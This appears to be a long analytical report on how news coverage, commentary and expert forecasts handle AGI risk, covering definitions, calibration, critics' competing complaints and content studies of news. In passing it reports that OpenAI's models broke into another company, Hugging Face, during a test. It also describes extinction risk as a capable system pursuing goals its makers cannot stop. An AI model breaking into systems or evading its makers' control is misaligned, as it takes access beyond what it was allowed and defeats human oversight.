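# How well informed is public debate about AGI risk? The evidence on news coverage, commentary and forecasts

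## What it means to say that public debate about AGI is badly informed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. Reporters, researchers and politicians argue in public about when such a system might arrive and how much good or harm it would do. They also argue about whether the public gets any reliable information on the subject.

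Critics with opposing views of AGI coverage both say that it misleads readers. The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote in *The media reckons with AGI* that most reporters scoff at AGI as a marketing stunt or science fiction. The technology critic Max Read made nearly the opposite complaint in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025). He thinks the leading columnists have adopted the industry's way of talking and so spread hype, meaning claims of benefit or danger that go beyond the evidence. Both may well be right, but only about different articles. Evidence can help settle the matter only once "badly informed" is clearly defined, and part of the difficulty is the meaning of AGI itself.

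### The terms

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this across ten equally weighted domains of cognition, based on a standard psychological model of human abilities. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, so by this definition AGI did not exist in 2025. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

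Four months later, in the *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that AGI already exists. Erika Johnson, who described the essay for their university, reports that their standard is the flexible competence of an individual person. They don't require a machine to know everything or master every task, because no person does. They think critics who demand perfect reliability or instant learning hold machines to a higher standard than people.

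The two groups could accept all of GPT-5's test results and still disagree by years about when AGI arrives, because one group thinks it already has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes an earlier case, from 2023, in which a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in a new model. Other researchers largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The dispute is also partly about the technology itself. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the *Nature* essay that high benchmark scores do not demonstrate flexibility in the real world.

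The dates that experts give also depend on how the question is worded. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in late 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and full automation a 50% chance by 2098. The definitions sound almost alike, and AI Impacts does not know why the dates are 56 years apart. A journalist could cite either one as "what researchers expect".

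Forecast dates may also refer to different stages of the same development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human review, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole sectors. Software spreads much faster than wiring, so the gap for AI may be shorter. According to the report, much disagreement remains even after people agree on definitions, and colleagues with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

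A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI or something similar will arrive. The *stakes* are how large the benefits and harms of advanced AI would be, and how likely each is. The harms range from *present harms*, such as the bias, fraud and job loss that AI already causes, to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. An *extinction estimate*, often called "p(doom)" in the field, is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Many such estimates concern *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. According to Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the forecasting group AI Futures defines "far" as a lead over the best humans twice as large as their lead over the median professional.

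People can be wrong about when AGI will arrive and still be right about how dangerous it is, because expecting it soon doesn't require expecting disaster. Prakash Narayanan, a guest in the podcaster Liron Shapira's *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, expects AI systems to start improving themselves within a year, yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". By contrast, Gary Marcus, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, calls a recent warning exaggerated about timing but still disconcerting and plausible.

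### Three ways to be wrong

Commentary can be wrong about *outcomes*, by predicting something that does not happen. It can be wrong about *informed opinion*, by misstating what the people who study the question think. It can also fall short of *good practice*, by leaving out what a reader needs to judge the claim, such as the definition, the probability, the source or the source's interests.

A claim can pass one of these tests and fail another. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, once predicted that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Gideon Lichfield points out in the Taipei Times that the United States now has a shortage of them. A reporter who quoted Hinton accurately and explained who he was and what he based the claim on did nothing wrong, even though the forecast failed.

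Experts can also be wrong as a group, or at least change their minds. In the 2022 round of the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2059, according to Portfolio, so it moved 17 years closer in two years. Suppose such a system arrives in 2035. A reporter who wrote in 2022 that researchers expected it around 2059 would have described informed opinion accurately but passed on a bad forecast. A columnist who wrote "2035, and the experts agree with me", with no argument, would have got the date right but misrepresented the experts and given readers no reason to believe the prediction.

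A small error is enough to misstate informed opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if everyone carries on as usual. They defined a catastrophe as around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) told its readers of "a 10 per cent chance" that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. That single figure for AI as a whole is a smaller claim than a chance above 10% for each of 18 risks. NDTV did rightly print the threshold, which readers needed because a loss of $100 billion is very far from extinction.

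Interests matter because the word AGI can be worth money. Read pointed out in Columbia Journalism Review that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to leave the partnership once its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Readers ought to know about that clause when they hear an OpenAI executive say that AGI is close. Definitions matter more fundamentally, because nobody can check a vague claim against outcomes. Jonas Kaiser, in *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, found that American journalists mostly write plain "AI", whether they mean AGI or generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A sentence like "AI will soon do everything" gives no date and does not specify the system.

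### Calibration, and the forecasts that nobody can score

Even a precise forecast is hard to score if it is given as a probability. But we can check whether the forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

Take ten events, each of which she put at 70%. If seven happen, her probabilities match the record. If only three happen, she was overconfident. Luck matters a good deal with so few events. If the ten are independent of one another, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time. She will see five or fewer about 15% of the time, and three or fewer about 1% of the time. So three out of ten counts heavily against her and five out of ten hardly at all. (Calibration is also not the whole of accuracy. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated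 and no help to anyone choosing a coat, so scoring rules also reward forecasters who tell likely events from unlikely ones.)

A single event is almost no evidence of how good a probability forecast was. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sound, because it allowed a 30% chance of that outcome. One case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

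Extinction estimates are even harder to check. The economist Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *The problem with P(doom)* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Nobody would be left to check the forecast if that happened, and if it didn't, someone who said 10% could reply that he gave survival a 90% chance. A safe decade would also barely help a reader choose between a forecaster who said 10% and one who said 1%. If the reader trusted them equally at the start, the odds between them would become 0.90 to 0.99, which shifts the reader's trust from 50–50 to about 48–52.

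Harford describes a partial solution to this problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who made forecasters name measurable events and deadlines, has joined a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters. These range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of humanity. People can score the forecasts of smaller disasters by checking whether they happen. But they still have to assume that skill at forecasting smaller disasters carries over to larger ones, and they can't test that by scoring either.

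In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that extinction estimates rest on no validated model or method, though they think forecasting in general is worthwhile. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that the forecasters are clueless because their estimates vary so widely. Her examples, given in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), run from 0.38% to 30.5%. They exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the 30.5% is for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200, while the 0.38% is for complete extinction by the end of this century. Much of the gap probably still reflects real disagreement.

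We therefore have to judge coverage of extinction estimates by informed opinion and good practice, because we can't use outcomes as a standard. A reader can reasonably expect a story to report experts' estimates correctly, to state what event each estimate refers to and by what date, and to make clear that the number is someone's judgment.

### Who takes part, and since when

Reporters and columnists carry most of the debate to the public, and podcasters now reach large audiences too. Company leaders are both subjects and sources of the news, and they have products to sell. Researchers speak from universities and from inside the companies, and campaigners press for treaties or a halt. Many people have more than one of these roles. Hashim, for example, edits a publication about AI and is also grants director at Tarbell, which funds AI journalism. Public intellectuals also join in, often to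 accuse each other of arguing badly. The psychologist Steven Pinker has written that predictions of doom rest on an underdeveloped idea of intelligence, and the blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's writing on the subject dishonorable.

For years the debate about AGI risk took place mostly in specialist books, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. News coverage of AI surged in 2023, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. That March an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and in May several AI company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear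 war. But for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, the people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, and attention went mainly to AI's economic promise and risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Harford called p(doom) "suddenly mainstream" after a resignation at Anthropic in September and Hubinger's estimate.

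### What each kind of evidence can show

In *content analysis*, researchers code a sample of texts by fixed rules and count what the texts contain. They can show how often news stories omit a definition or rely on company sources, and which *frame* a story uses, meaning the angle that makes some facts prominent and leaves others out. These counts help researchers judge whether the stories followed good practice, but not whether they were true or whether anyone believed them.

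To find out how coverage affects what people believe, researchers need experiments in which some people read one version of a story and others read another. A good experiment can show that the way a story is framed changes what readers think, but researchers have to question the same readers again later to learn how long the change lasts. The experiment also doesn't show whether the readers' beliefs became more accurate.

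Surveys make it possible to compare what the public believes, what experts believe and what journalists say experts believe. The comparison is reliable only if the experts surveyed are representative. About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its survey probably underweights people at the leading AI companies. Even a perfect survey would measure only what experts believe, and they may all be wrong.

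Only scored forecasts test commentary against outcomes. One source is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute repeatedly asks questions about AI to experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. But as Sarma and colleagues note, no AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so no one's calibration on them can be checked, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over to an event without precedent.

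Finally, a researcher can trace a single claim from a research paper through the press release to the headline and see where it changed. Unlike an average, this can show who made a mistake. But it is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are, because people tend to trace the stories that went wrong.

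## The criticisms, from those who see hype to those who see denial

Most critics of AGI coverage have taken a side on AGI itself. We can still test their complaints, because each implies something about what reporters print, whom they quote or how forecasts turn out.

### Company forecasts repeated as news

In *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, Marcus accuses podcasters and New York Times commentators of passing on company forecasts as fact. His main example is an interview with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Times podcast Hard Fork. Marcus says the hosts, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, never asked Amodei about earlier forecasts whose dates he had since pushed back. He also says they accepted Amodei's claim that AI would soon write nearly all code, although Anthropic was advertising plenty of jobs for software engineers. Marcus faults the Times for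 letting Newton do the interview when his partner worked at Anthropic.

Marcus could be more careful himself. He writes that Amodei predicted in 2023 that AGI would come in two or three years. In the passage he quotes, Amodei sets a lower bar, saying that a model that seems like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation "could" arrive by then. Marcus limits his charge to columns and podcasts, and he praises the paper's news reporters, who revealed that the "driverless" car company Cruise had more people working in remote operations than it had cars.

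The media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen extends the charge to news reporting in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He reviewed the academic research for the Reuters Institute and concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take their claims at face value. Most of the studies he cites predate the boom in generative AI and are about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of how the press covers AGI forecasts. Nielsen also notes that many computer scientists have the opposite complaint, that coverage is negative and obsessed with killer robots.

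Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, warns that hype harms the public when policymakers believe it. He examines an interview in which the Times columnist Ezra Klein discussed AGI with Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's AI adviser. They first described AGI as a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better. They then weakened this to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", strengthened it again, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would fit that last description.

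The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because the promise that it will one day solve everything can justify any harm or expense today. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the ground that people are not set up to solve climate change together. By his reasoning, we should build more data centers because AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute also notes that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which contains the AGI clause, reportedly defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a definition that has little to do with solving climate change.

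Marcus, Salvaggio and the institute all cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% said that neural networks alone would not be enough. Salvaggio's title claims more than these results support. The questions were about methods and contained no date, so a researcher who thinks that scaling alone will fail may still expect somebody to find the missing idea next year or next century.

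Klein could fairly reply that he was reporting. According to Columbia Journalism Review, he told listeners that "person after person" from the AI labs and from government had told him AGI was about to happen. Insiders' expectations are news even if they turn out to be wrong. But a columnist can report them and also tell readers what the same people forecast before and what they stand to gain. To check the complaint, researchers could collect stories that carry a company's forecast and count how many mention the forecaster's record, define AGI or quote somebody without a stake in it. If Marcus and Nielsen are right, few of the stories will do any of these things.

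### AGI dismissed as a fringe idea

In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real and potentially catastrophic. Hashim writes that for decades afterward journalists gave both sides equal weight instead of taking the scientific consensus seriously, and he fears they are repeating the mistake with AGI. He grants that people have wrongly thought AGI imminent before, but argues that the AI companies may be right this time. Without regulation, he writes, they will make decisions for all of humanity while hardly anyone outside them is thinking about the subject. He wants newsrooms to stop treating AGI as a marketing stunt, put much more money into AI coverage, and ask how armies and police forces would use such systems.

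The climate comparison is imperfect because AI experts still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Hansen had temperature records and well-understood physics, and most experts came to agree with him. Quoting both sides misleads readers when nearly all the experts are on one side, which they aren't on AGI. So Hashim's comparison supports more coverage of AGI, but not coverage that assumes the companies are right.

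Klein and Roose made a similar appeal in the Times in March 2025. Klein's sources expected AGI within two or three years, and Roose thought most people were underestimating what was happening. Max Read replied in Columbia Journalism Review that the most prominent technology columnists are already believers. He finds the hard-line skeptics mostly on social media and among novelists, illustrators and other people whose living is at stake. Read suggests that Roose probably hears from them whenever he posts about AI and could easily mistake their views for the general mood. Read doesn't think AI is trivial, and he likes the idea that it may be the next printing press or internet. But he would like a prominent believer to explain why AI's promises deserve more trust than cryptocurrency's did.

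Read is talking about a handful of famous columnists, while Hashim is talking about most journalists. Hashim's evidence is about how journalists react when someone brings up AGI, which may differ from what they print. If he is right about their coverage too, researchers should find that stories about AGI are scarce or dismissive, and that readers don't know how many experts take it seriously.

Some campaigners think the press is ignoring a disaster. In *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira compares himself to the scientists in the film *Don't Look Up*, who cannot get anyone to care about an approaching comet. He plays a clip from a 2023 White House briefing in which the reporter Peter Doocy raised the warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, remarked on his delivery. David Sirota, who co-wrote the film's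 story, told Shapira that the risk should be "front of mind", though he does not count himself a doomer. The scientists in the film had worked out where the comet was going, so the comparison assumes that the danger from AGI is real, which is the point in dispute.

In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced an interview with Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, by saying that people had moved on from the fears of 2023. Six months later, critics complained that the press talked about little else.

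### Extinction warnings as a sales pitch

Bode's *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accuses the press of falsely telling the public that software was about to kill everyone. Bode thinks the technology industry talked reporters into it. In his view, the warnings help the industry by making its software look more capable than it is, preparing the way for protectionist laws, distancing executives from their own bad decisions, and distracting the public from less fantastical abuses. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) describes the threat of apocalypse as a way to misdirect both opposition and regulation. In France, Prévost (2026) wrote in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all") that the media panic delighted the industry.

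The theory explains why a chief executive would announce that his own product might end the world. The warning implies that the product is very powerful. The AI Now Institute adds that such warnings encourage the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. A large company can also afford strict safety rules more easily than a small rival can.

But many people who give the warning have no product to sell. Hashim names Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction included most of the major figures in both AI theory and development. Employees who resign and then repeat the warning, as Jacob Coxon did after four months at Anthropic, give up a salary. Soares wants the companies to stop,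 so he is unlikely to be speaking for their investors.

The warnings also predate the chatbots they are said to promote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. So the sales-pitch theory may explain why companies repeat the warnings, and perhaps why reporters hear them so often, but not where they came from.

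Academics profit from alarm too, since it brings them grants, invitations and book sales. A defender of the theory could point this out, but that turns the theory into the much weaker claim that everyone in the debate has interests, including Bode, who asks for paid subscriptions at the top of his article. The original theory predicts more specifically that companies will warn more when they are raising money and less when legislators start to act on their warnings, and that people who leave the industry will stop warning. Researchers could test this by checking when the statements were made.

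Bode also treats the warnings as a claim that software has become sentient, which makes them easier to dismiss. The argument for extinction risk requires only a very capable system, sentient or not, that pursues some goal in ways its makers can't stop.

### Extinction warnings as an ideology

Other critics accept that those giving the warnings are sincere but object to their beliefs. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping ideologies. Four of them (transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism) look forward to technology that remakes human beings. The other three are Rationalism, a largely online movement devoted to better reasoning; effective altruism, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources; and longtermism, which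 holds that we should give great weight to the far future.

In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) argues that reporters can't understand the AI race without knowing this history. In Torres's account, the movement wants to create posthuman beings and spread them through the universe, until trillions of digital people live in virtual worlds. Torres says the AI companies grew out of the movement and began as attempts to reach that utopia, and that profit became a major motive only after ChatGPT. Torres concludes that we should fear success as well as failure, because biological humans would probably die out if a company built a superintelligence that shared the movement's values.

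So Torres doesn't think the danger is imaginary. Torres also knows the subject well, having spent ten years in the movement and written a good deal of the literature on existential risk. Insiders support some of the history. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Rationalist forum LessWrong, claimed in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* quotes him at length. Habryka has a strong incentive to overstate his forum's reach, but even he claims less than Torres, who says that every major company in the race came directly out of the movement. That isn't true of Meta, one of the five companies on Habryka's list, which began as a social network.

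The TESCREAL label also covers people who want opposite things. Torres applies it to the founders of the AI companies and to Soares, who wants nobody to build what they are building, so the label can't explain their disagreement. The origin of an argument also doesn't settle whether it is correct. A reader who learns that a forecaster belongs to a movement has good reason to ask for better evidence, but the evidence the forecaster has already given may still be good.

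Some critics use the label mainly as a dismissal. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. Bender and Hanna, a linguist and a sociologist who host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, introduced their episode on it as "science fiction" based on "TESCREAL nonsense". Listeners can't tell from that description which step of the scenario fails.

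The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes a narrower demand in Freethink. She wants reporters who quote a warning to mention the Rationalists and effective altruists behind it and the donors who fund them, among whom she names the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. This is useful information that readers would expect about any other lobby. More recently, Weiss-Blatt accused a documentary, *The AI Doc*, of making the loudest doomers look reasonable by leaving out their wilder opinions, such as Yudkowsky's view that governments must be ready to bomb laboratories.

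These critics often appear on the same side, but they contradict each other. Bode thinks the warnings serve the AI companies, while Weiss-Blatt thinks they come from people who will use almost any means to stop those companies. When both views are applied to the same speakers, evidence for one counts against the other.

Some critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the extinction thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. Zuckerman (2026), in *Public Media vs. P(dystopia)*, reports a milder version from Marcus, who suggested that people talk less about p(doom) and more about "P(dystopia)", the chance that governments will use AI surveillance to stay in power. Experiments on readers could test whether concern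 about one risk reduces concern about the other.

### The speed of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that optimists and doomers both expect AI to transform the economy too quickly. In their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect a similar gap between invention and widespread use. Adoption is slow because people and institutions change slowly, and because hospitals and banks cannot take chances with unreliable tools. Even fast progress in the laboratory may therefore take decades to transform the economy. A technology that is "normal" in this sense can still have large effects, as electricity did when it changed nearly everything.

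The day AGI arrives may therefore matter little. In Columbia Journalism Review, Read similarly objects to the picture of Dr. Frankenstein throwing a switch and waking the monster. He wants reporters to look at how AI is already entering business and politics. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, jokes that everybody is sitting around waiting for the "AI rapture".

Critics of this view have two good replies. First, the slow steps may not slow down the AI companies. As soon as a new model is ready, a laboratory can use it to help design the next one, without waiting for a hospital to approve it. If that speeds up research, past technologies are a poor guide. *AI 2027* follows this reasoning. Second, some harms don't depend on wide adoption. One criminal with a capable system could do great damage before most offices had bought it.

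El Louadi used data to try to answer the argument about research. He found no case by November 2025 of an AI system that kept improving itself without human direction, and he drew two graphs to show that progress depends on human effort. Neither graph supports that conclusion. He calculated the line labeled as observed progress by using an established formula to convert growth in computing power into expected improvement. It would look smooth even if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

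The other graph compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, which he reads as diminishing returns. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, however the technology is progressing. His observation that no system had yet improved itself in this way is better evidence, though it only covers the period up to late 2025.

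The two views are hard to tell apart at present. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change in hospitals and law firms, and many people who expect AI research to speed up first expect the same for the next few years, so figures on how many firms use AI won't settle much. The views differ more clearly about the laboratories. If the critics are right, the companies should get more progress from each researcher and each unit of computing power as their models improve. The comparison with electricity looks much stronger if the companies don't see those gains.

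### Incentives that bend timelines

People may predict early dates for AGI because such predictions attract money and attention. Founders will struggle to raise funds, and safety researchers to sound urgent, if they say AGI is thirty years away. Marcus thinks a skeptic might reasonably ask whether Amodei keeps saying AGI is two or three years away to raise the value of his company.

Governments also respond to fear of rivals. According to the AI Now Institute, the Reagan administration put a billion dollars into its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, partly because it worried that Japan would dominate AI. The program did not meet its goals.

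Habits within a field can also keep predictions of early AGI in circulation. If researchers listen only to critics who offer an alternative method, they ignore anyone who simply says the current one will fail. Some people who expect AGI soon also withhold their reasons for fear of helping someone build it, so outsiders can't check those reasons. A few proponents of this argument call short timelines a scam. That implies an intention to deceive, which the argument doesn't require, because sincere people also drift toward beliefs that benefit them.

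Incentives can also push people to predict later dates for AGI or play it down, so an analysis that lists only the pressures toward early dates will find a bias toward early dates. Older researchers remember the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after grand promises failed, and they have reason to sound cautious. A professor can protect her reputation by saying that AGI is far away but useful applications are close. A company that wants to avoid new rules benefits if people see its product as ordinary software.

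Even with a complete list of pressures, we would know only which way people lean, not when AGI will come. Plenty of people had motives to exaggerate AI's near future in 2019, but over the next few years AI improved much faster than many skeptics had expected.

One way to measure the bias would be to compare people who know the same things but have different incentives. This is hard because, as Salvaggio points out, students rarely train for a career building something they think is impossible. If company researchers give earlier dates than academics, money may have changed their minds, or they may have chosen the job because of what they already believed. Following the same people as they change employers could help separate these explanations. Scored forecasts would also help, because a steady pressure toward early dates should produce errors that are mostly too early.

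### What happens in newsrooms

Critics who disagree about AGI often agree on why the coverage is poor, and one reason is speed. The journalism professor Marisa Porto told Straight Arrow News that reporters cover each new AI product but rarely go back to ask whether it worked or whether anyone used it. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic adds that reporters crowd around the same story because their social media feeds make it look as if the whole world is discussing it. Forecasts are especially likely to escape follow-up because they may fail years after they made news, when no reporter is assigned to write about them.

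Alarm also draws readers. Freethink reports that a Guardian article on worst-case AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion on best-case ones. The worst-case article's headline quoted Yudkowsky saying that everyone on Earth could drop dead in the same second, so the two articles differed in more than outlook. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, says in the Freethink article that shallow or sensational stories cost less to produce and often attract more attention, and that good technology reporting tends to appear in specialist publications that most people don't read.

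Few newsrooms have many reporters who know the subject. Hashim, who sees journalists' funding requests at Tarbell, says important AI stories go uncovered for lack of resources. When the journalist Adario Strange tried to interest colleagues in AI in 2022, he had little success until he brought in somebody from OpenAI to talk to them, so their introduction to the industry came from one of its companies.

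News organizations also take money from AI companies. The owners of New York magazine and The Atlantic have licensed articles to OpenAI. Read told Columbia Journalism Review that he asked to keep one of his articles out of the New York deal, but the lawyers said he couldn't do that or find out what OpenAI was using it for. OpenAI had apparently offered publishers between $1 million and $5 million for their archives, and Read guessed that his article might account for $5 to $50 of that. The journalist Sipho Kings complains of secret deals by big Western newsrooms and suspects that AI companies sponsor the events where media leaders praise the technology.

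These payments may matter more as other income disappears. Katherine Maher, the head of NPR, says advertising revenue for news has fallen by 80% in twenty years. Zuckerman worries that a few AI companies could become the only buyers for journalism and gain undue influence over it. That worry is reasonable, but he, Read and Kings cite no story that an editor softened because of a deal. The New York Times doesn't fit the theory very well, because it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in the same months that Marcus was accusing its columnists of cheerleading for the industry.

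Philanthropists pay for coverage too. Hashim was already working for Tarbell when he urged newsrooms to spend more on the kind of reporting it funds. He discloses the job, so readers can take it into account. A grant may let a reporter spend months on a story that advertising would never support, but it may also favor reporters who already think the subject is urgent. To find out whether grants or licensing money change coverage, we would need to compare the stories outlets ran before and after the payments began.

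Independent writers depend on their audience instead. Torres asks readers for support in the middle of the article that criticizes the press, and Bode does so at the top of his. Such writers have a reason to take a strong line even if nobody bribes them, because moderate newsletters are harder to sell.

### Checklists for reporters

Of the several critics who have published advice for journalists, Weiss-Blatt, in Freethink, gives the most practical. Whenever a story raises fears of AI out of control, she wants the reporter to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She also wants newsrooms to look beyond utopia and apocalypse, avoid language that gives AI human motives, and quote balanced people who have evidence. Porto, in Straight Arrow News, suggests asking whether a product solves a problem, who benefits and what the tradeoffs are, which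 are better questions for product launches.

Torres says every reporter on the subject should be able to answer seven questions from memory, starting with what TESCREAL means and what an existential risk is. Torres also supplies the answers, not all of which are neutral. Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Torres tells reporters that the term essentially means anything that would prevent a posthuman utopia, a reading of "potential" that many people who use the term would reject.

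Each list reflects its author's complaint. Weiss-Blatt wants to know who funds the doomers and says she is leaving the optimists aside. Her three questions work just as well on a chief executive who promises that AI will cure cancer, and a newsroom that adopts them should ask them of everybody. Her list omits two questions that matter for any forecast of AGI: what would count as AGI, and what the same person predicted last time.

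Some of the advice is also hard to follow. Weiss-Blatt would ban even the phrase "AI behaves", but a reporter covering a safety test has to describe what the system did, and "behaves" is a plain way to do so. A better rule may be to describe the action and leave out the motive unless the researchers have evidence of one.

Weiss-Blatt, Porto and Hashim all write from experience, and none cites a trial in which reporters who followed the advice produced better stories. Such a trial would not be difficult to run. An editor could give two groups of reporters the same press release but give only one group the questions, then ask readers of each group's stories what the company had claimed, how sure it was and what it stood to gain.

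## What content analyses of news coverage have found

Up to late 2024, researchers found much less about extinction in AI news coverage than critics' complaints of panic suggest, and a great many company sources. Many of the critics' complaints can be checked by counting. If the press is telling people that software will soon kill everyone, a large share of AI stories should mention extinction, and if reporters mostly repeat what companies tell them, most stories should include company sources. Several teams have counted both, in samples ranging from about two hundred articles to several hundred thousand.

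### How researchers count

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied coverage of AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. They searched a database for articles from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and kept the 208 that had AI as a main subject and mentioned it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students (the coders) followed a set of rules (the codebook) to record 40 features of each article, including whether it gave more space to AI's benefits or its drawbacks and whom the reporter cited.

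Whether coverage looks positive or negative can depend on which newspapers are sampled. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the 208 articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%, so coverage looks mildly positive. But 100 of the articles came from the Wall Street Journal, a business paper that published more about AI than the other two papers and covered it much more favorably. Without the Journal, costs outweighed benefits in 46% of the remaining articles, and benefits outweighed costs in 34%.

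Search terms also affect the results. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) draws on English-language articles from 27 countries that contained any of 41 terms. The terms include "driverless car", "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the articles probably have little to do with AI, and including them lowers the measured share about extinction. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so their large sample leans toward news that people can read for free.

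Codebooks define the same term differently. Vicsek and colleagues count only very positive expectations as hype, so their definition would include a column claiming that AI will cure every disease but not one claiming that it will end the world. Many critics of AGI coverage would call both columns hype.

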